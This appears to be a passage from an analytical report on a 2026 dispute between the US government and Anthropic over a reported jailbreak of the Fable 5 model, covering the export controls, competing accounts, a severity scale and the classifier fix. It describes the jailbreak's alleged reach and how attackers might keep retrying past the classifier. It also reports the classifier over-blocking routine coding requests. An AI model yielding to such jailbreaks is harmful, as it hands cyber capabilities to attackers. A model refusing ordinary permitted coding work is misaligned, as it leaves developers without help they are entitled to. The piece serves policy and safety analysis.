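The two sides also disagree about what happened on the phone. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version in a post on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Unnamed people on both sides gave further details to Fox Business and Axios.

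| Point in dispute | Officials' version | Version from Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act | Chief executive Dario Amodei called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it or withdraw the model | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
| Information given | Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns | The first call brought a demand and no details |
| Contact | The company told officials that Amodei could not be reached | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
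| What the technique unlocked | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Minor flaws that other public models can also find |

Outsiders can't check the first three points without records of the calls. The accounts of Anthropic's willingness to act may be closer than they look, since explaining why a problem is minor can sound like refusing to fix it. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. On this account, officials were reacting to the company's attitude as well as to the jailbreak.

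In February, Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on military use, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

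The order's legal basis is also disputed. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress and regulators hadn't designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. The government lifted the controls before any court had to rule on the question.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic based its case on its finding that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it names, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Kimi is probably the most important of these because it is an open model, so no government order can take it away from attackers.

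Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the technique enabled only secure code review, which they don't regard as an offensive capability. Moussouris also argued that defenders should regain access because they need to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Hers is the most useful outside opinion because she had read the report, though Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

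Officials were more worried about what the model might do next. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains the reasoning: if people can easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose risks large enough that the government would intervene if they came from any other technology.

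Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer that concern. The flaws in the report were already known, so they may have been easy to find, and the weaker models may have seen descriptions of them in training. The comparison is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique would have produced on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't describe a test on previously unknown flaws. A stronger test would run the jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same set of unpublished flaws. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found no more of them than Opus 4.8 did, the officials' fear would be hard to justify.

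Anthropic's draft severity scale, published the following month, makes the disagreement easier to locate:

| Measure | If Anthropic is right | If officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models give the same output | 4, because the technique opens Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | Not needed | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Fairly high: simple prompting and some work by hand |
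| Discoverability | Not needed | Moderate at first, then the top score once the press had described the technique |
| Result | CJS-0 (none) | CJS-4 (critical), or close to it |

The same report can therefore be rated at either end of the scale, depending almost entirely on capability gain. If the technique gave access to capabilities slightly beyond those of Opus 4.8, the gain would be 1 or 2, the other three measures would count, and the rating might fall in between, at medium or high.

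The case rates low on Anthropic's account of the facts, but that isn't independent support for the company, because it proposed these four measures on the day the controls ended, knowing how this case would score. Rating was still the weakest step in the whole episode, and an agreed scale could have helped on 12 June by focusing the argument on a question that engineers on both sides could test.

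### The new classifier

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. According to press accounts at the time, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" in the United States to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

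Anthropic satisfied the government by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, a much more modest fix than an unbreakable safeguard. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers the request. The classifier also adds to the wide safety margin that Fable 5 had at launch, so it blocks more requests for routine coding and debugging.

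Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how much the testers varied the wording. The figure applies to a known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. An attacker who kept trying would probably get past the classifier eventually, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help with an attack.

An attacker whose request the new classifier blocks may still get much the same answer, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, and it said in its June statement that other public models could do so without a jailbreak. The fix is therefore valuable only if the technique could have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 can't. The benefit is large if the officials are right about the jailbreak and close to nothing if Anthropic is, and in either case programmers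 have more of their requests blocked.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this weakness, and Anthropic's 99% figure is evidence against that if it holds up under rewording. She had also predicted that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders, which the company's admission about coding and debugging supports.

### Who tested the fix

Anthropic gave the new safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in Lutnick's department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agree that they are, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own assessment, so outsiders can't see which attacks it tried or how often they worked.

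If Anthropic reports the judgement accurately, it is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place on 12 June, when the Commerce Department treated one way around them as grounds for restricting the model worldwide. Lutnick's public explanation was shorter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them.

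Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, also helped with the repair. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers worked with Anthropic on the protections. She believes the result gives adversaries no significant new capabilities. Involving the original finder is good practice, because they know best whether the technique still works. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and wanted to sell the model again the next day, so its approval can't replace an independent test. FAR.AI, an outside group, ran static attacks in July and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it did not test this technique in particular.

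There is less evidence about the effect on harmless requests than about the effect on attacks. Anthropic said on 30 June that false alarms would rise, but gave no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about over-blocking before the suspension. Caylent's *Claude Opus 5.5*, a blog post from a cloud services company, instead reports a significant decrease in false positives in the company's own tests after Fable 5 returned. Caylent may have tested different kinds of work or a later version of the classifier. Its post also acknowledges that the model still flagged routine coding rather often. Neither account is enough to show whether the rate rose or fell. The biology update in August reduced a different set of false alarms.

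Some users also claimed that Fable 5 scored lower on benchmarks after its return, but nobody seems to have verified this. Even if the scores did drop, Anthropic may not have weakened the model. A benchmark with many coding tasks would set off the classifier more often, and Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged questions. A tester could check by counting the fallbacks and scoring Fable 5's own answers separately.

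### Monitoring and government arrangements since July

Anthropic's new team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock would help when a report arrives at night or sits unread. It would probably not have prevented this crisis, since Amazon's report had already reached the company and the dispute was about what the report meant. Anthropic also promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but by its own assessment the Amazon technique would not have qualified.

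Anthropic could also have searched past traffic for other people who had used the technique between 9 and 12 June, because it kept Fable 5 data for 30 days. It does not mention such a search in its account of the episode. The result would have been useful to both sides, because a response would have been less urgent if nobody else had used the technique.

According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's own commitments included giving the government early access to safeguards as well as models, computing power for testing, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments fill the gap in reporting that Amazon's telephone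 call exposed, although both sides still have to agree on which jailbreaks are significant.

OpenAI soon faced similar treatment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. The newsletter also cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models. In Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

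Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. AWS (2026) reports that the company has made it a "Covered Model", a category with additional rules on data retention, safety review and access. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it has released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests. The June comparison with weaker models therefore can't be applied to Fable 5.1. A technique that exposed no unusual abilities in Fable 5 might expose some in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic would have to repeat the comparison to find out.
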